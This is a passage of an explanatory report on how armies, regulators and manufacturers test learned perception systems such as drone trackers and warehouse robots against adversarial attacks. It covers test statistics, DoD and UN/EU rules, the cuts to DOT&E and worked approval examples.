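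Bastian also calls 1/R a proxy for operational security risk. But 1/R is the weighted sum of P, T and C, so it falls when an attack becomes stronger, faster or cheaper. In the ground vehicle example, it falls from 0.525 to 0.425 while the danger to the vehicle grows. R rises as the danger grows, but it doesn't measure risk either, because it leaves out how likely an enemy is to attempt the attack and what would follow from a failed mission. The weights may also differ between the two exercises, so a higher R for the drone would not show that it is more vulnerable than the ground vehicle.

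A rise in R would not fully confirm Bastian's hypothesis, either, because between the first and fourth experiments the red team gains eight months of practice against the same kind of vehicle as well as new tools. To separate the two effects, DARPA would need a second team with the same practice but only the old tools.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose an attack fails to stop the vehicle in every one of n runs. If the vehicle's true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually reject a value of p if this chance is below 5%, which gives

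n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Completing 59 runs without a failure supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the vehicle fails less than 5% of the time. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the 5% claim requires 93 runs in total instead of 59.

DARPA has not published how many runs it plans. If a team managed ten a day for seven days and none of the 70 failed, the results would support a failure rate below about 4%. But if the team divided the runs equally among the four access levels, each level would get only 17 or 18, and no failures at one level would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 15% there.

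Measuring a change in R takes many runs as well. Suppose the drone is known to complete exactly 80% of its missions undisturbed, and it completes 12 of 20 under attack. The best estimate of its success rate under attack is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. P could therefore be anywhere from 0.45 to about 1, where 1 means the attack had no effect. With T and C as in the baseline, the estimate of R is 1.67, but R could lie anywhere between 1.38 and 2.22. A measured rise of 20% in R between two such experiments could easily be due to chance.

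Measuring average speed takes fewer runs than measuring a success rate, because every run yields a number instead of only a success or a failure. The organisers still have to measure B again in each experiment, because Bastian plans increasingly difficult terrain. With an old value of B, they would blame the red team for slowness caused by rocks and bushes.

### Runs against an adversary who learns

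The formula for n multiplies the same chance of survival n times, which is valid only if p stays constant and the runs are independent. Even in ordinary tests, ten runs on one afternoon share the same light and dust, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between runs on the same day is 0.5, 60 runs spread over six days provide about as much information as 11 independent ones.

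A red team deliberately violates the assumption. DARPA expects it to learn from the assessments, so it will drop attacks that failed and improve those that nearly worked. Suppose the team has a 2% chance in each run of discovering an attack that works, and the attack then succeeds in 90% of later runs. The chance of 59 runs without a failure is 0.98⁵⁹, or about 30%. Nearly a third of such vehicles would therefore pass the test for a 5% failure rate, although an enemy who kept trying would eventually find the attack and then defeat them nine times out of ten.

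In a red-team exercise, the vehicle has no single failure rate, so more runs of the same kind would not help to estimate one. The organisers can instead separate the search for an attack from the measurement of its success rate. During the search, they record how many attempts, how many days and how much prior knowledge the red team needs. Once the team has found an attack, the organisers keep the attack and the vehicle unchanged and repeat the run under varied conditions. These runs give a success rate for that attack, and the usual formulas apply if the conditions vary enough.

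A seven-day event leaves little time to both find an attack and test it repeatedly. If the red team finds its attack on the sixth day and it succeeds in all 20 runs on the seventh, the result supports a success rate above 86% in that day's weather. The six-day search is a single observation, so it is weak evidence of how long another team would need.

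## How armed forces organise and judge robustness testing

SABER is a research programme, and its red team does not have to test a new drone before soldiers receive it. The ordinary testing done for every purchase determines what the drone must withstand. The US rules for this testing are public and have covered adversarial attacks since late 2024.

### From requirement to fielding

Suppose the US Army wants a small attack drone. An operator marks a vehicle on a screen, and software keeps following that vehicle even if jamming cuts the radio link. The main roles in such a programme are these:

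| Who | Task | Data they see | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and tests it first | Training data and shared test data | – |
| Programme manager | Runs the purchase and pays for most of the testing | Whatever the contract obliges the developer to hand over | A delivery that breaks the contract |
| Developmental testers | Guide the building of the drone | Shared test data | The test strategy, for the largest programmes |
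| Operational test agency | Tests the finished drone with soldiers | All of this, plus data withheld from the developer | A favourable verdict |
| Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | Oversees selected programmes for the Pentagon | Test plans and results | The operational test plan |
| Decision authority | Approves production and fielding | The testers' reports | The drone |

For major programmes, the law requires DOT&E's director to approve the test plan and report on the results before the full-production decision, but production can go ahead even if the report is damning. CBS News overstated this requirement when it reported that no weapon can go into full production without DOT&E's sign-off.

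The Army writes the requirement first, and testers measure the drone against it. If the requirement covers rain and darkness but not decoys, a drone that follows decoys can still meet it.

### What the Pentagon's manual demands

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to conduct operational and live fire tests of systems that use AI. Live fire tests examine whether a system survives attack and whether its weapons work. The manual covers tests of the model alone and of the model inside the complete system, including the people who use it.

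The manual's most useful safeguard is a set of test data that the developers never see. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a tracker, each of which is right 80% of the time, and compares them on the same 200 recordings. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 85% by luck, but it will score about 80% on new recordings. The manual therefore requires the operational testers to hold back an independent dataset that shares no examples with the developer's data and includes unfamiliar conditions.

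Like APRICOT, a withheld dataset is fixed in advance, so it cannot include an attack designed against the model being tested. Testers need the model itself to design such an attack. The manual tells them to seek access to the model's design and trained parameters through the contract. This access would allow a white-box attack, but the manual does not require one.

How firmly it requires adversarial testing depends on the paragraph:

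| Wording | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| "will involve" | Methods of measuring a model's performance, with robustness to adversarial inputs as one example |
| "may include" | Tracking the model's performance during training and testing, including under adversarial attack |
| "must include" | The model's interaction with other components and people, and the consequences of vulnerabilities, with no mention of adversarial attack |
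| "must include", for live fire tests | Counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation (querying the model), evasion and extraction |

The manual's firmest requirement is in the paragraph on live fire testing, which also includes an instruction to consider attacks on the sensors. But US law requires live fire testing mainly for major systems that protect their users in combat and for major munitions and missiles, so whether a cheap drone gets such a test may depend on how officials classify it. The manual also sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed and does not require attacks adapted to the system's defences, so a programme could comply by trying a few old adversarial patches from a public library.

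The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or to generative AI. It covers a tracker trained on labelled images, but not a flight controller trained in a simulator to dodge by trial and error, or a language model used to interpret the scene and suggest a target.

The manual still appears to be in force, though the evidence is indirect. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, does not list the manual, but it shows no replacement up to April 2026 for the parent rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). Changes are likely, because DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) announces an overhaul of test policy and manuals.

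### Guidebooks and new tools

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises the government teams that test systems while companies are still building them. It explains that these teams can no longer test many AI components comprehensively, partly because small changes in the input can alter the output. It recommends involving testers from the start and using mathematical proofs alongside physical tests. The guidebook leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions, so it does not fill the manual's gaps.

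A companion guidebook from the Department of Defense (2026), dated September 2025, covers autonomous systems. A February 2026 manual covers developmental testing against cyberattacks, which is relevant to attacks on the data link behind a sensor.

In March 2026 the Pentagon and the US intelligence agencies asked companies for a common system, called MYSTIC DEPOT, to test any supplier's AI (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'*, 2026). It should run automated attacks, simulate failing networks and resist attempts to game the scores. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, adds that it should show whether people and AI together do better than either alone. However, the published request describes the attacks as "adversarial prompts and attack patterns". Prompts are a way of attacking language models, so a harness built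 around them would be of little use for testing defences against a false radar echo.

In the same month, the Army also asked industry how to protect its models from poisoned data and manipulated inputs, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (2026). By then, the manual had required live fire tests against both for more than a year.

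### The cut at the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilian posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the authorised posts by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
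| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The starting figure is uncertain. GAO's table adds up to 89, but Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 posts from the same audit, of which 106 were filled. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defence official who counted 82 civilians on the staff. All agree on the 30. Cyber testing has recovered most of its posts, but the land area, which would probably handle the Army's drone, has recovered only one of 15.

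The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Each authorised post now covers 3.8 programmes on average, up from 3.0 or 2.1, depending on which earlier figure for posts is right. The cut to DOT&E does not explain the whole decline, because some programmes left the list when they finished testing or the Pentagon cancelled them. POGO, a group that campaigns for government oversight, cites the Army's new rifle in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* as a programme that lost this scrutiny.

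Staff told GAO that they had to assess programmes outside their expertise. One gap is in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing. The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. Oversight is most limited for programmes fast-tracked for fielding, which might well include the drone. DOT&E had 15 of about 110 such programmes on its oversight list in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

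These figures measure oversight. GAO reported no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault that DOT&E had missed because of the cut. A year is a short time for such a case to emerge, and it would be harder to find with fewer people looking.

### Speed and independence

Hegseth's memo described much of DOT&E's work as redundant and projected savings of $300 million a year. He later said that the Pentagon would "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The reasoning is that soldiers are in danger while they wait years for a well-tested drone. The argument is stronger for learned models than for most equipment, because an enemy can make even careful test results obsolete within weeks by repainting his trucks.

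DOT&E's annual report calls for largely merging company, developmental and operational tests, so that testers find faults while repairs are still cheap. GAO (2025) also favours repeated rounds of building and testing to deliver complex weapons quickly. But neither approach requires fewer independent testers, and nobody seems to have published how much sooner any weapon arrived because of the cut in their numbers.

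Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* accepted that the cut to DOT&E could speed up fielding but feared the loss of independent oversight. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety scientist quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, saw it as a signal for faster adoption of AI without rigorous checks. DOT&E also lost senior civilians who could deal with the heads of weapon programmes as near equals, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

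Independent testers are especially important for adversarial tests, because the result depends on how hard the testers try. A test of a drone's range gives much the same result whoever runs it, but a team that wants the drone to pass an adversarial test can choose weak attacks. If the Pentagon merges the stages of testing, it would therefore need to keep the red team and the withheld data outside the programme manager's control.

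DOT&E has also removed its annual reports from public view, including ones that had been available for years. An official said adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since even unclassified details can help an attacker who lacks access to a system. But Congress required publication, and without the reports outside researchers lose one of the few sources for comparing laboratory results with operational tests.

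The Pentagon now plans to rely more on use in the field to judge autonomous systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October 2026 letter under which the armed forces will decide which systems to buy in quantity based on competitions, exercises and combat. The work is meant to lead to a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a Pentagon memo has since set near-term deadlines for the command.

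Combat is the most realistic test, and it includes an enemy who adapts. But many failures in combat go unrecorded, and good results against one enemy are weak evidence of how a system will perform against another with better decoys. Combat data are therefore more useful for finding new problems than for showing that a known one is rare.

### What became of the 2023 Air Force study

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined the testing of AI-enabled systems for the Air Force in 2023. They found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable way of doing this testing and recommended putting a senior leader in charge of it. They also called for more expertise among testers and more work on adversarial attacks.

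The Pentagon's manual and guidebook have since given all the services a common process, which partly addresses the first concern, though it is unclear whether the study prompted these documents. The Air Force does not appear to have said publicly which recommendations it carried out. On expertise, the Pentagon as a whole has moved in the opposite direction. Its Responsible AI division had filled only three of ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which summarises another GAO audit.

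### Britain, NATO and other states

The British Ministry of Defence issued its rules on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. Each main part of the ministry appoints a senior officer responsible for AI, project teams assess risks over the system's whole life, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. These rules make it clearer than the American manual does who is responsible for a bad decision, but the manual gives more detail about test data.

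Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) supplies much of the technical knowledge. In late 2023 it joined American and Australian partners in Australia for a trial called TORVICE. Robotic ground vehicles carried out missions while a team attacked them with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with satellite navigation. The trial was closer to operational conditions than almost any published experiment, but the partners do not appear to have released failure rates.

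NATO does not approve its members' weapons, but it adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including reliability, and in 2024 it called for an alliance-wide network for testing AI. Shared tests would be valuable because allied forces exchange sensor data, so one country's vulnerable detector could put a false target on another's map. Until members agree on which attacks to test and how to score the results, countries will find it hard to interpret each other's certificates.

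Little is public about how China, Russia or Israel test military AI against deliberate attack, so it is unclear how thorough their tests are.

### Whether to field the drone

The officer approving the Army's drone should first find out which rules apply. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires realistic developmental and operational tests for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It exempts unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the same tracker on a reconnaissance drone, even if artillery fired at the positions the drone reported.

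Under the 2023 version of the directive, a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has chosen counts as semi-autonomous and does not need the review by senior officials that many autonomous weapons do. The Army's drone seems to qualify. But if the tracker switches to a decoy or a passing bus after the link fails, the drone attacks something that nobody chose. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes wide disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The officer would do better to ask how the drone behaves when deceived than to rely on its category.

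Suppose the testers report these invented results:

| Test | Flights | Lost the target | Switched to another object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 100 | 8 | 0 |
| Radio link and satellite navigation jammed | 60 | 9 | 1 |
| Decoys and painted vehicles | 40 | 10 | 2 |

The two errors need separate limits, because a drone that loses its target and aborts is wasted, while one that switches targets may kill the wrong people. The drone switched in 3 of 200 test flights, or 1.5%, but that average depends on the mix of tests. If half of real missions met decoys, 30% met only jamming and the rest met neither, the expected rate would be 3%. The figure for decoys is also very uncertain, because 2 switches in 40 flights are compatible with a true rate between 0.6% and 17%.

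The officer should therefore ask for the results of each kind of test, with the number of flights and the range of rates consistent with those results. The file should also record who chose the decoys, what those people knew about the tracker and how long they had to improve their attack. Tests on stored images, such as running the JATIC tools on the withheld dataset, can supplement the flights, but they can't show whether the drone recovers its target two seconds later.

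Some gaps should block approval for use without a radio link:

- Nobody independent of the developer and the programme manager has tested the tracker on withheld data.
- No red team with knowledge of the tracker has tried to make it switch targets. Without a link, no operator can correct the error.
- The testers have counted lost targets but not switches.
- The drone has no tested way to abort when the tracker is uncertain or its two cameras disagree.
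- Nobody is responsible for monitoring the drone in service and withdrawing it if it starts to fail.

The last gap is common enough to check for. KJZZ reports that GAO surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. In a self-assessment list, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) asks whether teams have clear indicators for retiring a system. For the drone, one indicator might be a second confirmed switch within a month.

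Other gaps in testing justify restricting how the drone is used. If nobody has flown it over snow, the officer can approve it for other terrain. If the red team has not finished its work, the officer can require a live link throughout the attack, so that an operator can abort when the tracking box jumps to the wrong vehicle. The drone loses its main advantage under that restriction, but soldiers can start using it and collect data.

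The officer also has to compare the drone with what soldiers use now. In the invented results, the new drone stayed on its target in 50 of 60 flights under jamming. If the current drone reaches its target in only 20% of such flights, waiting six months for more tests would leave soldiers using a drone that usually fails under jamming. A high rate of lost targets might then be acceptable, but an unknown rate of switching targets would not be, at least near civilians, because the current drone fails mostly by missing.

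Approval cannot last indefinitely, because engineers will retrain the tracker. The 299 faultless flights needed to support a claim that the switching rate is below 1% would take about a month at ten flights a day, so a test team cannot repeat them for every version if the model changes every week. The team can instead run each new version on all the stored recordings, repeat the flights in which decoys succeeded, and save the full series for larger changes. The officer should decide in advance which changes count as large, since the programme manager will be under pressure to call them small.

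## How industry and its regulators organise robustness testing

A civilian manufacturer mostly tests its own product, and a regulator or an inspection company checks the evidence, whereas an army tests equipment before deciding whether to buy it. The manufacturer's engineers list the ways someone could attack the product, rate each risk and test the protections. They then write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the product is safe enough to sell, and watch for new attacks after the sale.

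### From threat list to approval

UNECE's cybersecurity regulation for road vehicles, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), known as R155, makes much of this work compulsory. New cars in the EU have had to comply since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its security management system, and a separate approval for each type of vehicle. A national authority, or a testing company it appoints, examines the documents and tests a vehicle.

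Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under R155, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page by Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. A lidar supplier therefore can't obtain it. The carmaker has to identify the risks that its suppliers introduce and pass the security requirements on to them.

R155 does not prescribe a method for rating risks. VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from a company that sells vehicle security products, recommends building the management system on ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's cybersecurity standard. One method in that standard gives points for everything an attacker needs. A total of 25 or more means that an attack is very hard to carry out, and 13 or less means that it is easy. A patch that hides pedestrians from a camera might score as follows:

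| What the attacker needs | Model secret | Model leaked, tools public |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six months: 17 | One week: 1 |
| Skill | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 30 | 4 |

The standard's example matrix raises the risk from 2 to 5 on a five-point scale if the attack could kill somebody, even though the car itself is unchanged.

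The rating also affects what the authority tests, because under R155 the authority checks a sample of the protections and concentrates on risks the manufacturer rated as high. It may therefore never run a track test of a patch rated 2. The manufacturer must keep its assessment current and report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work, but it has to notice the leak before it can raise the rating.

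These duties continue after production ends, for as long as vehicles of that type are in use, but it is less clear how an authority can enforce them. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a document with questions for a UN working party about the legal basis of such duties and which authority they address.

### What the vehicle rules require

None of the main vehicle documents explicitly demands a test with adversarial inputs to a learned model:

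| Document | Position on adversarial inputs | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| R155 | Risk analysis, no specific test | Tests of the protections the manufacturer chose |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Risk analysis, no specific test | Evidence that the vehicle meets its security goals |
| ISO 21448 | Excludes attacks | A search for situations that a working system misjudges |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No clause devoted to attacks | A safety argument for the vehicle's AI |

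R155 comes closest to covering adversarial attacks in its list of threats, which includes false satellite messages, interference with sensors and tampering with the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor. A 2023 amendment improved the explanations of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), but the list still does not mention adversarial patches or learned models.

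Some of the protections listed in R155 are poorly suited to these threats. To counter sensor interference, it requires security controls on systems with remote access, but these would not stop a laser pulse. It also suggests comparing data from different sources to detect manipulation, but this cross-sensor check fails when one object deceives both sensors.

A manufacturer can't ignore adversarial patches, because R155 requires it to consider relevant risks beyond those listed and to find another protection where a listed one is insufficient. But R155 defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components. A manufacturer could argue that a printed pattern on a wall is not such a threat, and an authority could reasonably disagree.

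ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the system misjudges the situation, for instance when low sun hides a sign. It excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate misuse. An advertiser's poster and a vandal's patch may confuse the camera in the same way, yet only the poster clearly falls under ISO 21448. Patches go untested if the safety engineers leave them to the security team and the security team treats them as a perception problem.

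ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, to AI. It covers datasets, virtual and physical tests, and renewed approval after retraining. It sets no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk, on the grounds that uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too fast, so manufacturers have to make a separate safety argument for each project. A related document on automated driving, ISO/TS 5083, "outlines cybersecurity considerations", according to BSI, the British standards body.

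### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because two treaties apply. One of them, UN Regulation 185, is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. It was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

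The second text, a global technical regulation, also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each country is expected to start adopting all or part of the regulation, or explain why it can't.

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). NHTSA's list of the draft's contents includes no separate test with adversarial inputs. The law firm Sidley says that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. One authority could therefore ask for a test with an adversarial patch, while another might approve the same vehicle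 without one.

An automated vehicle must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers explain how they apply this benchmark and treats no approach as better by default. A careful driver would not overlook a pedestrian because of a patterned shirt, so a vehicle that did would seem to fall short. The benchmark is less useful for laser attacks on lidar, because people have no comparable sense.

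Monitoring could also miss such attacks. A proposal on reporting cybersecurity issues would require manufacturers to report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit, whether or not an attacker had compromised the unit. A printed patch does not compromise the control unit, so a manufacturer might still record the failure as an ordinary perception error.

### Plants and machines

IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, divides a plant into zones and assigns each a target security level. Level 1 is meant to stop accidental misuse, and level 4 to stop skilled attackers with extensive resources. Suppliers that follow the series have to test their product's protections, send it malformed data and try to break into it. The series also requires checks on the form and content of inputs, but a tank-level reading frozen at 60% can pass because 60% is a valid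 level.

IEC 62443 requires security tests but does not mention inputs designed to fool a learned anomaly detector. The standard is voluntary unless a law or a customer requires it. A plant owner who wants a test against such inputs may therefore have to write it into the purchase contract.

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Where the risks justify it, the regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard. Manufacturers must consider such attempts in their risk assessments, but the regulation does not prescribe an adversarial test.

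An independent body must check a machine if software with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function. For most other machines, manufacturers can declare compliance themselves. It isn't clear whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving, so one manufacturer could seek an independent check while another with a similar product declares compliance itself.

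### The EU AI Act and general AI standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to alter their output. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against attacks that the article names, including data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause mistakes). Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against measures and thresholds set beforehand. Together, the two articles make adversarial testing hard to avoid where such attacks are a real risk, but they don't specify which attacks to use or what counts as a pass. The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

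Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, because the EU regulates their AI through vehicle law. It also does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. That exemption would cover the Army's attack drone but not a robot sold to both a military depot and supermarkets.

The Act's high-risk duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment effective 27 July moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as managing critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

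Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original April 2025 deadline for writing them, and in October 2025 they agreed to speed up the work. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act once the EU has listed that standard in its Official Journal. Without a listed standard for robustness, the company has to make its own case that its protection is appropriate.

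Three other documents help with parts of the job:

- ISO/IEC 24029 describes ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, including mathematical proofs of the kind behind robustness certificates. It sets no pass mark.
- The European standards body ETSI published a security baseline for AI, first as TS 104 223 in 2025 and later as EN 304 223. It requires developers to design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and to carry out security tests before release, but leaves the choice of attacks open.
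- MITRE ATLAS catalogues the methods that attackers use against AI, with case studies. It serves the same purpose as the NIST taxonomy in drawing up a threat list, and contains no test requirements.

### A warehouse robot

Suppose a manufacturer is designing a robot that carries pallets among workers at up to 1.5 metres per second. A simple laser scanner near the floor stops the robot when anything enters the zone ahead. A neural network combines data from a camera and a second lidar to recognise people and obstacles above the scanner's beam.

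ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires the floor scanner to detect two test cylinders, one about as thick as a leg and the other about as thick as a body lying down. The standard also requires that dangerous hardware failures occur less than once in a million hours, but this limit covers only random faults, not attacks.

If the manufacturer relies on the scanner alone for safety, the network may need no independent check. But the scanner can't detect a worker leaning into the aisle from a raised platform. If the network has to stop the robot in that case, it performs a safety function and may need to be assessed by the independent body and comply with Article 15. The manufacturer also has to check how the amended AI Act divides responsibility with the Machinery Regulation.

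The engineers then draw up a threat list, perhaps with the help of MITRE ATLAS, and turn it into a test matrix:

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern on a work vest | The whole network | A dummy in the vest leans into the aisle | Contact |
| Load shaped to escape detection | The whole network | The load hangs at head height | Contact |
| False laser signals | The lidar's make | The aisle is empty or contains a dummy | Contact, or too many needless stops |
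| Replayed sensor data | One controller | Old readings hide a dummy | Contact |

Three light levels, three speeds and two approach angles give 18 conditions for each attack, or 72 combinations in total.

The acceptance limit depends mainly on the manufacturer's guess about how often attacks occur. Suppose the robots sold so far have a million such encounters with people a year, and an attack affects one in 10,000, or 100 a year. If the manufacturer accepts one contact in ten years, the robot may fail in at most 0.1% of attacks. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes 2,995 test runs without a failure. If the manufacturer instead assumes an attack in one of 100,000 encounters, the limit rises to 1% and 299 runs are enough. No public data show which assumption is right.

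Five runs in each of the 72 combinations would total 360, which is enough to check the average failure rate against the 1% limit. However, a system could pass all five runs in one combination and still have a 45% failure rate there, and an attacker can choose to strike when it is dark. The manufacturer should therefore let an independent team search for the worst combination and use most of the runs to test it.

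| Step | Fixed by a law or standard | Left to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Threat list | It must cover foreseeable malicious attempts | Which attacks count as foreseeable |
| Scanner test | Cylinders and reliability level | Choice of scanner |
| Network test | Thresholds set beforehand, if the AI Act applies | Attacks, conditions and number of runs |
| Acceptance limit | No figure for attacks | The limit and the assumed number of attacks |
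| Monitoring | A monitoring plan, if the AI Act applies | Which events lead to a new test |

The results go into the safety case. In its *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), the British engineering company HORIBA MIRA proposes that the safety case for an automated vehicle include evidence about the vehicle's operation, the safety analysis, the tests and the management system, along with an argument for why this evidence is sufficient. For the robot, the weakest part would be the assumed number of attacks, so the safety case should state it openly.

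After the sale, the robots can log every disagreement between camera and lidar. A cluster of disagreements in one aisle could mean a dirty lens or a deliberate pattern, so someone has to inspect the aisle. The higher assumed attack rate predicts about ten attacks in the first 100,000 encounters, and the lower rate predicts one. If the logs reveal most attacks, a single confirmed attack would favour the lower rate, while five would make it untenable.

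### Fixed pass marks or a reasoned case

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members build most of the cars sold in the United States, wants objective criteria. US law requires safety standards to be stated in measurable terms because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need to know whether they comply. The Alliance objects that the draft UN rules give no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so testing could go on indefinitely. It also argues that judgements about a company's internal processes depend on who makes them.

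Another reason to use fixed pass marks is that a company with skilled writers can produce a persuasive safety case for a mediocre product, and customers cannot compare two safety cases the way they can compare two stopping distances.

The main reason against detailed requirements, which ISO gives in ISO/PAS 8800, is that the technology changes too fast. The document's history supports this. ISO published it in December 2024, and by 10 February 2026 the Serbian standards institute's catalogue listed it at stage 90.92, ISO's code for a standard due for revision. HORIBA MIRA favours safety cases because they leave companies free to demonstrate safety in different ways.

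Attacks make the problem worse, because manufacturers can prepare for a published test. A network trained on the attacks in a fixed test could pass it every year and still be fooled by newer adversarial patches. A scanner test that uses two cylinders to represent a worker's legs stays useful much longer, because legs don't change in the way attacks do.

The two sides agree more than they appear to. The Alliance supported adopting the UN rules but criticised their simulation requirements as too prescriptive because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework.

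For adversarial tests, it would make sense to fix the testers' effort and let them choose the attack. A regulator could require that an independent team have full access to the network for 20 working days, define a failure as contact with the dummy, and set the number of repeat runs for the best attack found. The test would then improve as attackers' methods improved. It would cost more than showing the robot a standard patch, though. The regulator would also have to check the testers, because a weak team would pass more products than a strong one.

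Under R155, an authority must enter its methods and minimum performance levels in a secure UN database before it grants its first approval, and other authorities have 14 days to comment. This lets authorities move towards common levels and update them without rewriting the regulation. But the database is not public, so independent researchers can't check whether any authority has set a level for attacks on learned perception.
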